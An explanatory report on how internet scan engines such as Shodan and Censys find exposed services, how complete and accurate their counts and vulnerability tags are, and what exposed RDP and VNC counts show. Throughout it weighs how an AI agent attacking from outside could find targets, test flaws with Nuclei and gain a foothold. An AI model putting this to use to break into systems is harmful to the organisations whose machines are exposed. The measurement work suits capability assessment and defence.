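# Internet-facing exposure measured by Shodan, Censys and similar scanners, and what it means for AI agents that must break in from outside

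## How internet scanning works and where an outside attack begins

Internet scanning means sending a short message to a very large number of addresses on the public internet and recording which ones reply. Several organisations do this continually, and some, such as Shodan and Censys, let customers search the results. These searchable services are called scan engines. Security teams use them to find equipment they had forgotten they owned, researchers use them to count machines with outdated software, and criminals use them to pick targets. When a news story reports how many thousands of firewalls are open to attack, the number usually comes from a scan.

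The same numbers also matter for AI agents, which are language models that run tools and choose their next action with little or no human direction. Researchers who test how well these agents attack networks often start them at or near a way in, whereas an attacker on the internet has to find one first.

### One machine, seen from outside

Suppose a machine has the address 203.0.113.10. This is an IPv4 address, the older of the internet's two kinds, and in practice scanners can probe about 3.7 billion of them. Every message to the machine also carries a port, a number up to 65,535 that identifies which program should receive it. On this machine, a web server waits for messages on port 80, and a remote desktop program, which lets someone control the machine's screen and keyboard from elsewhere, waits on port 3389. Each of these programs is called a service. Nothing answers on the machine's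 other 65,533 ports.

A banner is the text or data a service returns when a scanner contacts it. Shodan's manual page *Data Types* gives the example of an ordinary web server whose banner includes the line nginx/1.1.19, which is the name and exact version of the server software. If the machine at 203.0.113.10 returned that line, anyone who contacted port 80 would learn both facts without logging in. Some banners contain more detail. Shodan's *Search Query Fundamentals* reproduces one from a Siemens industrial controller that includes its model, serial number and name, S7_Turbine. Banners have no common format because whoever runs the scan decides what to record. For VNC, another system for remote control, Shodan records whether the owner has switched off authentication, according to its page *What is a banner?*.

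### A light probe, then a full exchange

Nearly all combinations of address and port give no response, so a scanner that attempted a full exchange with each would spend most of its time waiting. Scanners therefore send a light probe first to find the ports that respond, then carry out a full exchange with those ports to identify the service behind each one.

*ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) describes the light probe used by the free scanner of the same name. The scanner sends a single packet to request a connection. Usually nothing comes back, so the exchange ends after one packet. If the machine exists but no program is waiting on that port, it normally sends a refusal, for a total of two packets. If a program is waiting, the machine accepts, and the scanning computer immediately sends a third packet to break off the connection.

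Much of ZMap's speed comes from storing very little during a scan. Older scanners such as Nmap track every connection in progress and resend lost probes, but ZMap keeps no list of connections. It visits addresses in a scrambled order to avoid flooding any single network. To get the next address, it multiplies the current one by a fixed number *g* and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2³² + 15, a prime slightly larger than the number of possible IPv4 addresses. With a suitable *g*, the sequence passes through every address once before returning to its starting point, so ZMap has to store only *g*, the first address and the current one. To recognise genuine replies, it computes a code from the target's address and a secret key, and writes the code into probe fields whose values come back in the reply.

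An answer at this stage shows only that a service may exist, because firewalls and similar devices along the route sometimes accept connections for machines that run nothing. This is one reason why *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) says the tool on its own can discover only potential services. Censys therefore publishes nothing from the light probe alone. According to *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), the engine queues each answering port for a second program, which makes a full connection and works out what is there. The program waits in case the service sends data first, then tries the protocol that normally uses the port, then other common ones. A wrong guess can still identify the service, as when a web request gets an error message from a mail server. The program then completes the protocol's opening exchange and saves a structured record. A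 later step derives the software, its version and the device's maker, in part by comparing the record with a library of about 10,000 fingerprints.

Shadowserver's *Accessible RDP Report* shows the same sequence for remote desktop. Shadowserver is a non-profit that scans the whole IPv4 internet every day for 70 protocols. Its scanner sends port 3389 a request to begin a remote desktop session. If the host agrees, the scanner tries to fetch its certificate, the file a server presents to prove its identity. It also checks for BlueKeep, a flaw from 2019 that let an attacker run code on the machine without a password. Shadowserver then sends the network's owner a report with one line per host. A sample line from 2022 gives a time, an address in Helsinki, port 3389, and N for BlueKeep.

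### Why engines cannot scan everything every day

Durumeric, Clark and colleagues put Censys's output at about 26.5 million probes a second. If it spent all of them on a single port, a pass over the internet would take

3.7 billion ÷ 26.5 million ≈ 140 seconds.

Scanning all 65,535 ports at 26.5 million probes a second would take about 106 days. That rate looks right, since it comes to 2.3 trillion probes a day and Censys advertises 2 trillion scans a day on its website. *Predicting IPv4 Services Across All Ports* (Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric, 2022) estimates that the same scan would take 5.6 years on a more ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. Scanning faster does not help much, because networks block scanners that send too much traffic, and an engine that raises its rate can end up seeing less of the internet.

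A hundred days is far too slow for results that people want to act on. Izhikevich and colleagues scanned the same 0.1% of the address space twice in June 2021, ten days apart, and 9% of the services had gone by the second scan. Censys therefore scans some ports and networks more often than others. Every day it scans roughly 200 ports across all of IPv4, half chosen because they respond most often and half because of the protocols officially assigned to them. This takes around 740 billion probes, a third of its daily total. It also scans 300 ports daily on large cloud networks, where machines change quickly. A background scan of all ports takes about nine months to complete. According to Censys' *Scanning FAQ*, the engine also rescans every known service whose record is more than 24 hours old. Xpanse, a commercial rival, makes much the same compromise. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning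 cadences*, it scans about 250 common ports twice a week and the rest at a low background rate.

The remaining ports matter more than one might expect. Izhikevich and colleagues write that a scan of port 80 alone misses 97% of the web services on IPv4, and that security-critical devices are up to five times more likely to turn up on unusual ports. Their answer was to predict. Their system, GPS, begins with a small random sample of addresses and scans every port on each. From that sample it calculates conditional probabilities such as

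P(port A is open | port B is open, the software on port B, the host's network).

If nearly every router of one make that shows a login page on port 80 also answers on port 8728, the system probes port 8728 on each such router it finds and skips that probe elsewhere. GPS found 92% of services using 131 times less bandwidth than an exhaustive scan, though this figure excludes ports on which two or fewer addresses responded. Censys now runs several dozen models built on a similar idea. A one-off device on an odd port, with nothing similar in the sample, will probably stay unseen until the background scan reaches it.

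### Who does the scanning

Shodan was the first of these search engines. In *Happy 10-Year Anniversary!* (2019), its founder recalls launching it in November 2009 on a refurbished Dell in his bedroom closet, and imagining that companies would use it to see who had bought their products. In 2013, two free tools made scanning the whole internet much faster. ZMap, from the University of Michigan, could check one port across all of IPv4 in under 45 minutes from a single mid-range machine, a job that took Nmap weeks or required many computers. Masscan was faster still. On the blog Errata Security (2013), its author claimed 25 million packets a second from a desktop processor with an unusually fast network card, which is nearly the rate Censys reports today. Censys followed in 2015 as an academic project of the ZMap group, with weekly scans of 11 protocols, and later became a company. Its developers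 list ZoomEye and Netlas among the engines that came afterwards. FOFA, another competitor, is run from China, as is ZoomEye. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues note that attackers have used ZMap too, and that variants of Mirai and Medusa, two families of malware that hijack household devices, incorporated it between 2021 and 2023.

### From a listed device to a usable way in

A search result is not yet a way in. Five conditions lie between the two, and each is narrower than the one before:

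1. Listed: the device appears in an engine's results.
2. Live: it is still at that address and port, and still answers.
3. Exposed: it answers connections from anywhere on the public internet.
4. Vulnerable: it runs software that contains a known flaw.
5. Exploitable: it is vulnerable, and its configuration lets an outsider use the flaw.

Suppose a small engineering firm owns a VPN gateway, the device that staff working from home use to reach the office network. (Gateways, firewalls and load balancers are called edge appliances because they sit at the border of a network.) An engine scanned the gateway yesterday, so it is listed. It still responds this morning, and does so from any country because the firm's engineers travel. Its login page shows a software version, and the maker has warned that an outsider can run commands on devices with that version by sending a malformed upload request.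 The gateway therefore meets four of the five conditions. It is vulnerable but not exploitable, because the flaw is in a file-sharing feature that the firm's administrator never switched on.

The gateway could easily have dropped out as a target sooner. If the firm had replaced it last month, an engine slow to delete old entries might still list it. If the administrator had started allowing connections only from two branch offices' addresses after yesterday's scan, the gateway would be live but no longer exposed. Some makers also ship fixes without changing the displayed version number, so anyone relying on the banner would wrongly call a patched device vulnerable.

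Engines can check the early conditions from outside, though with very uneven accuracy, but they mostly cannot check the last one. Company security teams run unsafe code against their own machines to test them, and attackers run it against other people's. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues write that public scanners are not free to do this, and that building a safe test for a given flaw is slow manual work and sometimes impossible. Even harmless messages carry some risk. Censys once sent a probe that followed the protocol correctly but set off a bug in some Juniper routers, with bad effects on a large number of devices. For most products, then, published counts cover only machines that are exposed, or that appear vulnerable from their version number.

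These conditions also cover only entry through a known flaw. A fully updated remote desktop service fails the fourth condition, but an attacker who guesses the password still gets in. The count leaves out unpublished flaws and exposed devices that the engines have missed. So a count of exposed systems greatly overstates the number of ways in, while a count of exploitable ones would understate it. This is partly why CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises organisations using Censys to ask why each exposed service needs to be running. The firm has a good reason to run its gateway, but there is usually none for a test server left over from an old project.

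### Initial access and the foothold

Initial access is the step in which an attacker first gets into an organisation's systems. It gives the attacker a foothold, a position inside the network from which the attack continues. At the engineering firm, an attacker might gain initial access by exploiting a flaw to run a command on the gateway, or by logging in to it with an employee's stolen password. The foothold would then be control of the gateway or of that employee's account. From there, the attacker maps the internal network, collects more passwords, moves from machine to machine and reaches the files worth stealing. These later stages happen largely on private addresses that no public scan can reach.

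Exposure counts are therefore relevant to initial access and to very little after it. Even for initial access they are incomplete, since an attacker can get a foothold through a deceptive email or a corrupted software update without any exposed service. It is debatable how much of initial access they cover. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues call internet-facing infrastructure the top initial attack vector, and give as examples flaws in file-transfer software, compromised Fortinet firewalls and VPN logins with stolen credentials. Their company sells tools for finding such equipment, so their claim calls for some caution, although it rests partly on breach reports by other organisations.

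An AI agent that starts outside, with no foothold and no hint about where to look, should be able to find candidate targets quickly. It could query a scan engine or run ZMap itself, though many cloud providers forbid scanning and Censys now withholds its most sensitive data, including data on vulnerabilities, from users without a specific need for it. Getting from a candidate to a foothold is harder, and how hard depends largely on whether the agent needs to break into a particular victim. An agent that will take any victim can search the entire internet, where even a tiny exploitable fraction of a large exposure count leaves many systems it could break into. An agent with one named target is limited to that organisation's external attack surface, meaning everything belonging to it that anyone on the public internet can reach. For the engineering firm, this may be a website and a single gateway.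 Some of Censys's customers have hundreds of thousands of exposed assets, and Durumeric, Clark and colleagues report that companies of that size can struggle to notice when a new one appears or to work out who inside the company owns it.

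## How complete and accurate the scanners are

Scan engines can miss a machine, list one that is no longer there, or label one wrongly, and these errors affect anyone who uses them to pick targets or count exposed machines. The most detailed evaluation is by Censys's own staff, published by Durumeric and colleagues in 2025. In August 2024 they compared Censys's database with a random sample of the internet and with four competitors. They were evaluating their employer's product, so their rankings of competitors need some caution. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested Shodan in a different way that same summer, and the two studies roughly agree where they overlap.

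### Censys against a random sample

Nobody has a complete list of Internet-facing services to measure a scanner's coverage against, so the Censys team used ZMap to approximate one. For a week from 20 August 2024, they scanned a random 0.1% of all combinations of IPv4 address and port and found 4.1 million apparent services. They then discarded the 0.2% of hosts that gave nearly identical responses on more than 20 ports. Such a host seems to run a service on every port, and these apparent services would have outnumbered all the real ones in the sample.

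The team found that Censys already listed 98% of the remaining services on the ten most common ports, 97% on the top 100, and 62% across all ports. A count of something that nearly always runs on a common port, such as web servers on port 443, should therefore be close to complete, but a count that has to include unusual ports could miss more than a third of the services.

These percentages cover only services that a scanner can reach by IPv4 address. Censys does not scan IPv6 addresses comprehensively. Most websites respond only to requests that include their domain name, because many share one address. Censys finds these websites separately, from public records of domain names, and the 62% does not include them.

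Shodan, FOFA, ZoomEye and Netlas do not provide random samples of their data, so comparing Censys with them required another method. The team generated 10,000 random addresses and looked up each one in all five engines. They then tried to connect to every listed service, from a different network than the one Censys normally scans from, and discarded those that did not answer. This left a pool of live services listed by at least one engine.

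| Ports | Censys | Shodan | FOFA | ZoomEye | Netlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 96% | 80% | 63% | 82% | 63% |
| Rest of the top 100 | 92% | 40% | 62% | 54% | 27% |
| All other ports | 82% | 10% | 43% | 26% | 3% |

Censys scores 82% on the unusual ports here but only 62% against the random sample, even though the random sample also includes the common ports, where Censys does best. The 82% is higher because its pool contains only services that at least one engine found, which overstates every engine's coverage. Suppose there are 100 live services, of which Censys lists 62 and the other engines list 14 that Censys lacks. Censys then has 62 of the 76 services in the pool, or 82%, and the 24 that no engine found are not counted. The 62% is the better guide to how much of the internet Censys covers, and the 82% is useful only for comparing engines.

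No engine's list contains all of another's. Censys had 96% of the live services that Shodan listed and 90% of those on FOFA or ZoomEye, while each competitor had between 39% and 57% of Censys's. An attacker who queries several engines will therefore see somewhat more than any one of them publishes. The breakdown by country rests on 625 hosts in the United States, 100 in China and 59 in Germany, too few to say much about any one country.

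### Dead and duplicate records

Each engine also advertises a total. To estimate how much of it was real, Durumeric and colleagues multiplied the total by the share of records that were still live and by the share that were not duplicates. For Shodan this gives

810 million × 0.68 × 1.00 ≈ 550 million.

| Engine | Listed | Still live | Not duplicates | Estimated real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
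| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 100% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 100% | 550 million |
| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 20% | 65% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 99% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 63% | 270 million |

ZoomEye lists more than four times as many services as Shodan but has fewer live ones, mainly because its records are older. Some were more than three years old, whereas Censys had scanned everything it listed within the previous 48 hours. Ranking the engines by how recent their records were gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This makes it less likely that a quirk in Censys's own test connections produced the accuracy ranking, because the dates came from the competitors.

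When a service stops answering, an engine that deletes the record at once will temporarily lose machines with brief network faults, while one that waits will keep counting machines that their owners have taken offline. Censys tries again from its other scanning locations over the next 24 hours and deletes the record after 72 hours. Censys says its overall total is an underestimate because it deletes dead services faster than it finds new ones on unusual ports.

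The database query printed in the paper's appendix probably favours Censys, because it leaves out records that Censys had already marked for deletion. The team searched the other engines through their ordinary interfaces. A Censys customer who does not add the same filter may see a higher share of dead records than the 8% in the table.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2025 Delft study by Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, provides some outside evidence on Shodan. The team collected 104,930 endpoints (an endpoint is one port on one address) that Shodan had listed in the first three weeks of July 2024. When they checked these between late July and mid-August, about 27% did not answer in a typical round. The Censys staff's figure for Shodan implies that 32% were dead. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, since the Delft list contained only hosts that Shodan had labelled vulnerable and was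 up to several weeks old, but they are close enough to make the Censys estimate believable.

### When the label is wrong

Even when a service is online, a scanner can mislabel it. The Censys team looked at industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and utilities. Few enough of these are online that the team could download and test nearly every result from each engine. Shodan listed about 216,000 devices under CODESYS, a widely used controller system, but about 2,600 were real CODESYS devices.

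Old records cannot explain a gap of more than 80 times. According to Durumeric and colleagues, Shodan identified CODESYS by looking for anything on port 2455 whose reply contained the words "operating" and "system", and hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers fit that description. Censys applies a label only if it can complete the protocol's opening exchange. It listed 2,700 CODESYS devices, of which 2,500 were real. Shodan had the same problem with fuel-tank gauges, listing 299,000 when 2,900 were real. For Modbus, a common industrial protocol, Shodan listed 36,500 devices and the team confirmed 22,600, or 62%. Since only 68% of all Shodan records were live, old records could account for most of the Modbus error.

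Censys also made errors, listing 21,000 devices as speaking a protocol called DIGI when only 7,500 passed the check. Part of Shodan's error may come from how the team searched, since they sometimes selected records by Shodan's internal module name when they found no better filter. Even so, Shodan's raw CODESYS total was off by two orders of magnitude as a count of exposed controllers. Matching a host to the organisation that owns it introduces further errors.

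### What one location misses

What a scanner finds also depends on where it scans from. *On the Origin of Scanning* (Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2020) compared simultaneous scans of the whole IPv4 internet, run in October, November and December 2019 from universities in Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States, and from Censys's network. Its best estimate of the hosts that existed was every host that completed an exchange with at least one location. With a single probe per address, a typical location missed between 1.6% and 8.4% of hosts serving unencrypted web pages, between 1.5% and 4.6% of those serving encrypted ones, and between 8.3% and 18.2% of those running SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

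About half of the missing hosts were missing only temporarily and appeared in another of the three scans. Sending a second probe immediately rarely helped, because whatever stopped the first usually stopped the second too. Scanning from two or three well-separated locations raised coverage of web hosts to 98 or 99%.

Blocking accounted for many of the other missed hosts. It affected Censys most because Censys scanned far more often than the universities. Censys saw 92.5% of web hosts, against an average of 97.2% for the universities. Three hosting providers accounted for 67% of the unencrypted web hosts that Censys could never reach, although they ran less than 4% of all unencrypted web hosts. Censys could not reach 43% of web hosts in Bangladesh or 27% in South Africa, mainly because one of these providers blocked it.

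These figures are historical, and Censys's losses today may be quite different because it has since changed its scanning addresses and now scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong. Location still matters for anyone scanning alone, including an AI agent working from one rented server. In 2019 more than 100 American networks, most of them belonging to small financial, healthcare and utility companies, were unreachable from the Brazilian university. An attacker in Brazil would have had to rent a server elsewhere to see them, which is fairly easy.

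### How often the engines return, and who can block them

Engines publish little about their schedules, and most do not say which addresses they scan from. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, identified scanning addresses from the engines' own published results. Some servers include a visitor's address in their replies. A MySQL database, for instance, may refuse a connection with a message naming the address it refused. When an engine scans such a server and publishes the reply, it also publishes its own address.

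The researchers searched for these replies and collected 1,407 addresses belonging to Censys, Shodan, FOFA and ZoomEye. They then looked for the same addresses in traffic from March 2023 to March 2024 at 28 honeypots (decoy systems that record whoever contacts them) in Tokyo, Singapore, Beijing and Shenzhen.

None of the four engines scanned every port each day, and they prioritized different ports and services. A fifth of FOFA's traffic went to seven ports. Shodan and ZoomEye spread the same share over 29 ports, and Censys over 49. ZoomEye focused unusually heavily on services that attackers abuse to flood other networks with traffic. Because of differences like these, the engines' results differ even when every record is fresh.

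The honeypots also showed how hard it is to hide from the scanners. FOFA replaced its scanning addresses roughly every three months and ZoomEye's changed irregularly, so a blocklist soon goes out of date. Moving a service to a nearby port helps little, because the engines also try neighbouring ports, such as 3388 to 3390 for remote desktop. But Wu and colleagues did not see Censys or Shodan retire many addresses, so an administrator could block those two with some success. That would remove the machine from the best-known counts but leave it reachable by everyone else.

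Huang and colleagues summarise older measurements of how often Shodan scans. Bennett, Abdou and van Oorschot (2021) set up virtual machines around the world, and each received an average of 176 Shodan scans a day. Tundis and colleagues (2021) ran eight honeypots and found that the longest gap between two Shodan scans was around 15 days. Both findings can hold because 176 scans a day, spread over thousands of ports, can still leave a given port unscanned for two weeks.

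The Delft researchers saw similar unevenness when they put test servers online for a week. Four of the servers ran the same web server software on the same port. Shodan scanned one of them five times and the others once or twice, although the researchers had requested scans of all four equally. A Shodan total taken on one day combines observations from roughly the previous two weeks.

### Two ways to call a machine vulnerable

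Engines also list which machines have known security flaws, but these listings are much less accurate. The easy method is banner-based detection. The engine converts the software name and version in the banner into a standard product identifier, looks that up in a public list of flaws and affected versions, and assigns every matching flaw to the host without testing the machine. In 2024 Shodan tracked 8,199 flaws this way and marked the results "unverified".

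Mistakes can enter at each step. Manufacturers write product names inconsistently, so the lookup may fail or return the wrong product. The list may also be incomplete. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 207 flaws in Siemens-related industrial equipment. For 15% of the flaws, the written description named an affected device that was missing from the machine-readable list. An engine relying on the list would miss those devices.

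The most common explanation for false alarms is backporting. Suppose the developers of a program fix a flaw in version 2.4 by releasing version 2.5. Many organisations do not want 2.5 because its other changes might break something, so their software supplier applies only the fix to version 2.4. The machine no longer has the flaw, but its banner still shows 2.4. Any engine that relies on the banner will keep listing the machine as vulnerable until the owner moves to a later version, perhaps years afterwards.

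A server's configuration can also make scan results misleading. For example, version 2.4.49 of the Apache web server has a serious vulnerability that can't be exploited when the server uses the default settings.

In payload-based detection, the engine sends the host a harmless request designed to draw a particular response only from a flawed system. For example, a flaw in Grafana, a program for displaying data on dashboards, let outsiders read files by requesting a specially written path beneath its plugins folder. A tester can request a file that should be out of reach and see whether it comes back. Each flaw needs its own test, which is why Shodan had only 38 of these "verified" flaws. A negative result can also be wrong, because a firewall may block the test request but let through an attack written differently.

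### The Delft comparison

Huang and colleagues used a free scanner called Nuclei to check both kinds of label. Nuclei tests for each flaw using a template, a small file written by volunteers that contains the request to send and the response that identifies a vulnerable host. In May 2024, Nuclei had templates for 103 of the flaws that Shodan tracked.

The researchers tested templates on deliberately vulnerable software running in containers, which are isolated packages that run on an ordinary computer. Of the 25 templates they could try for banner-tagged flaws, six missed the flaw, and the researchers got four of those working. The final set had 37 flaws. Shodan tagged 20 of these from banners, and all 20 templates had passed the test. Shodan tested for the other 17 with payloads, but only three of those templates had passed, largely because products such as Microsoft Exchange are very hard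 to run in a container. The researchers assumed that the remaining 14 templates worked about as well.

For hosts, they searched Shodan for every endpoint it had tagged with any of the 37 flaws in the first three weeks of July 2024. Some lists were very long, so they randomly sampled at most 15,000 endpoints per flaw, which produced the 104,930 endpoints. Choosing hosts that Shodan could evidently reach avoided penalising it for networks that block it.

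Between 28 July and 17 August they went through the same routine five times. They used ZMap to find out which endpoints were answering, which took about 14 minutes. They then ran all 37 templates against those endpoints, which took a little over three days, and waited a day before starting again. In all this produced

104,930 endpoints × 37 flaws × 5 rounds ≈ 19.4 million results.

The researchers repeated their scans in case owners patched their machines partway through. They discarded failed scans and endpoints whose results changed between rounds, which left 81,681 endpoints. They also collected Shodan's tags for the same endpoints over the same three weeks and compared them with the scan results.

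#### Banner-based tags

For 18 of 21 flaws, the Nuclei results contradicted more than 95% of Shodan's banner-based detections. (The 21 include two payload flaws, out of 17, that Shodan also tags from banners, and leave out one banner flaw whose scans mostly ended in errors.) Shodan tagged 956,543 endpoints with a 2017 Apache flaw, but the matching Nuclei template found no vulnerable machines in the sample.

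Six of the 37 templates never found anything, including five for banner-tagged flaws. When a template finds nothing, every Shodan detection of that flaw counts as contradicted. Those five flaws would therefore be among the 18 with more than 95% of detections contradicted even if their templates worked in a container but failed on real machines. Leaving them out still gives 13 of 16, so the broad conclusion holds.

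Huang and colleagues' second argument seems weaker. For the two flaws that Shodan checks both by banner and by payload test, they found no overlap between the endpoints marked verified and those marked unverified. They take this to mean that Shodan's test results contradict its banner-based tags. But if Shodan changes the label to "verified" whenever its payload test succeeds, no endpoint could carry both labels, and the overlap would be zero no matter how accurate the banner-based tags were.

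A payload test comes closer to showing that a machine is exploitable than that it is vulnerable, so some of the "false positives" probably do run flawed code, in a configuration where outsiders cannot reach the flaw. Their owners would still be wise to update, but the flaw is no use to someone trying to break in from outside.

Shodan warns that its unverified results contain many false positives and calls them a starting point for investigation. In the Delft study, most of the vulnerable machines that Nuclei found were not on the banner-based lists, which suggests that the lists are a poor starting point. But the sample covers about 20 of the 8,199 flaws that Shodan tags from banners, and the researchers think the tags for some of the others may be more accurate.

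#### Payload-based tags

The Nuclei scans confirmed Shodan's payload-based detections much more often. For 11 of the 17 flaws, they confirmed more than 90% of the detections. But for ten flaws, the researchers found 2 to 36 times as many vulnerable endpoints as Shodan reported. Shodan had missed over half of all the vulnerable endpoints they identified.

It is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to Shodan. The Nuclei templates could be giving false alarms, and 14 of the 17 had never passed a test. The three that had passed gave mixed results. For Metabase, a data analysis program, the template confirmed Shodan's detections and found about ten times more. For Grafana, the template and Shodan mostly agreed. For Bitbucket, which stores program code, the template contradicted nearly all of Shodan's detections, perhaps because the template works only where the owner has left a code repository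 open to the public.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. Every endpoint in the sample had a Shodan tag in July, but the tags the researchers retrieved for the following three weeks covered only 34,351 endpoints. They relied on the earlier finding that Shodan revisits hosts within about 15 days. If it takes longer to revisit some hosts, a machine that Shodan had correctly tagged in July could look like one it had missed.

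Because every endpoint came from Shodan's lists, the study could not count vulnerable machines that Shodan had never tagged with any of the 37 flaws. The true number missed could well be higher than the comparison suggests.

The researchers repeated the exercise with ONYPHE, a competing engine that concentrates on flaws attackers are known to use, and got similar results. For eight of ten flaws, their own scans confirmed more than 95% of ONYPHE's detections and found between 1.1 and 104 times as many vulnerable endpoints as ONYPHE did. In a direct comparison, Shodan and ONYPHE disagreed more often than they agreed on eight of ten flaws.

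An attacker can test for vulnerabilities directly instead of relying on either engine's tags. The Delft team tested some 77,000 responsive endpoints for one flaw in about an hour and a half, using software that anyone can download. An AI agent able to run Nuclei could do the same with an engine's list of a product's installations, though it might set off alarms. That list may therefore be more useful to an attacker than the engine's vulnerability tags.

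### Forty-three machines with known answers

Comparing scanners with one another cannot show which is right, so Huang and colleagues ran a small test with known answers. They chose ten flaws and set up 43 containers, 19 vulnerable and 24 safe. They put the containers online for a week, each with its own public address, and ran Nuclei against identical copies on a local machine.

With Nuclei, the researchers correctly identified 15 of the 19 vulnerable containers and raised no false alarms. The four misses came from two templates that they already knew to be broken. Shodan detected 12 of the 19. It listed four others as safe or failed to identify the service, and had no data on the remaining three. It raised two false alarms among the 24 safe containers, one for Apache 2.4.49 with its default settings and one for an officially patched build of the web server Jetty with the same version string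 as the flawed build. Shodan classes its test for the Jetty flaw as verified, so that label does not guarantee that it has checked for the flaw itself.

The network traffic was consistent with this. On port 8080, the researchers recorded 1,774 different requests from Nuclei over the week, 11 from ONYPHE and 8 from Shodan. They saw no requests from ONYPHE or Shodan aimed at a specific flaw. On port 61616, Shodan only connected and read the banner. Engines that scan the whole internet cannot spend much effort on each host.

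In this test 86% of Shodan's positive results were correct, which seems at odds with the banner-based tags that are wrong more than 95% of the time. The difference is probably due to the mix of machines. Of the 43 containers, 23 ran an affected version of the software, and 19 of those 23 were vulnerable, so a scanner that only matched versions, but did so perfectly, would have been right 83% of the time. On the real internet, machines whose banners still show an old version have had years to accumulate patches, backports and harmless settings. Because most of the affected-version containers in the test were vulnerable, it is weak evidence of how often such a tag is right on the real internet. Its more useful result is that Shodan's two false positives both came from the four safe containers that shared a version with a vulnerable one.

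### Which way each error pushes a count

Some of these errors make a published count too high and others make it too low, but they do not cancel out because their sizes vary greatly by product and engine. The table gives the best available measurement of each. Any estimate of an intruder's chances would have to account for these errors.

| Source of error | Effect on the count | Size, where measured | Measured by |
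|---|---|---|---|
| Records of services that have gone | Too high | 8% of Censys's records, 32% of Shodan's, 90% of ZoomEye's | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Duplicate records | Too high | Over a third of FOFA's and Netlas's records | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Machines that answer on every port | Too high | 0.2% of hosts, but more apparent services than all real ones | Durumeric and colleagues |
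| Labels based on keywords | Too high | CODESYS on Shodan: 216,000 listed, 2,600 real | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Flaws inferred from a version number | Mostly too high | Over 95% contradicted for 18 of 21 flaws | Huang and colleagues |
| Services on unusual ports | Too low | Censys misses about 38% of services across all ports | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Scanning from one location | Too low | In 2019, 1.6–8.4% of unencrypted web hosts and 8.3–18.2% of SSH hosts | Wan and colleagues |
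| Payload tests that miss flawed hosts | Too low | 2 to 36 times more hosts for ten of 17 flaws, if the Nuclei templates are right | Huang and colleagues |
| Long gaps between scans | Either | Up to about 15 days for Shodan | Tundis and colleagues |

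## Counts of remote desktop and forgotten services

The counts start with remote desktop because an attacker who gets past its login screen controls the machine. Windows computers usually use Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), while VNC works on almost any computer, including the panels operators use to run pumps and production lines.

### What an open remote desktop gives an outsider

Most exposed RDP servers offer a login page where anyone can try guessed or stolen passwords. GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning traffic, logged about 58,000 password-guessing sessions against RDP from one network in 48 hours. According to Shadowserver, the certificate a server presents before login often contains the machine's name.

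Some servers still have BlueKeep, a 2019 flaw that lets attackers in without a password. Network Level Authentication blocks this attack from anyone without an account by requiring users to log in before the server opens a session. Rapid7, which sells vulnerability scanners, found that 92% of RDP servers used this setting in its 2020 series on exposed services, *NICER Protocol Deep Dive*. Rapid7 thought that this and prompt patching might explain why BlueKeep never became the disaster people had predicted.

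VNC can be worse because an owner can turn off the password, which lets anyone who connects see the screen and click on it. What an intruder can then do depends on what the screen shows. A locked Windows desktop still requires a password, but a pump's control panel may accept commands without one.

### Forescout's count from Shodan

In early 2026 the security company Forescout searched Shodan for RDP and VNC services. Forescout has a commercial interest in large totals, because the article reporting them recommends its own secure remote access product as the replacement for the exposed services. But it also published figures for much smaller groups within those totals.

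| Group | RDP servers | VNC servers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, according to Shodan | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |
| On networks tied to a named industry | 91,000 (5%) | 29,000 (2%) |
| Open to BlueKeep | Over 19,000 (1%) | – |
| No authentication | – | Nearly 60,000 (4%) |
| No authentication, showing an industrial control panel | – | Over 670 (0.04%) |

(The article's list of key findings gives 8 million RDP servers. This is evidently 1.8 million with the first digit lost, since the body of the article has the smaller number.)

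Forescout also reports that 18% of the RDP servers run versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. That is a share of the roughly 1.62 million hosts whose versions it lists. Another 42% run Windows 10, which lost ordinary support in October 2025. Owners can pay for further updates, but Forescout could not tell from outside who had.

An unsupported version of Windows is only weak evidence that an attacker can get in. Of the roughly 284,000 unsupported hosts, about 253,000 run Windows 8 or Server 2012. BlueKeep affects only Windows 7, Server 2008 and older versions, which account for at most 31,000 hosts in Forescout's table. If most of the 19,000 BlueKeep hosts are among them, the majority of these older machines never received a fix that has existed for seven years. Forescout does not say whether Shodan tested the 19,000 hosts or inferred the flaw from a version number. If Shodan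 inferred it, the true figure could be much lower.

No scan can count the servers with easily guessed passwords. Forescout writes that default, weak and shared passwords are common on remote access systems, but gives no figure. Among RDP servers, those with easily guessed passwords could well outnumber those vulnerable to BlueKeep. They also matter more to an outside attacker, since Rapid7's decoy servers in 2020 recorded far more attempts to log in with lists of passwords than to exploit BlueKeep.

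The 60,000 VNC servers without authentication are the easiest targets in the count. While browsing Shodan's screenshots, Forescout's researchers noticed that some VNC servers displayed the same image, an advertisement for a botnet (a collection of hijacked machines that its owner rents out). About 16,000 devices showed it on 21 February, and almost 40,000 did by 20 March. The botnet got in where authentication was off, so these devices probably belong to the same 60,000. If so, it had broken into about two thirds of them by 20 March.

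SecurityWeek reported that Cyble, a threat intelligence company, had earlier found just over 8,000 VNC servers without authentication. The two companies may have searched differently, so the sevenfold gap is poor evidence of growth.

### Taking out hosting providers and honeypots

Forescout narrowed 1.8 million exposed servers to 91,000 by looking at who runs the network each one is on. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with a number and a registered owner, and a public Stanford dataset called ASdb sorts the owners by industry. Forescout left out most of the servers because they were on networks belonging to internet providers or hosting companies, so it could not assign them to an industry.

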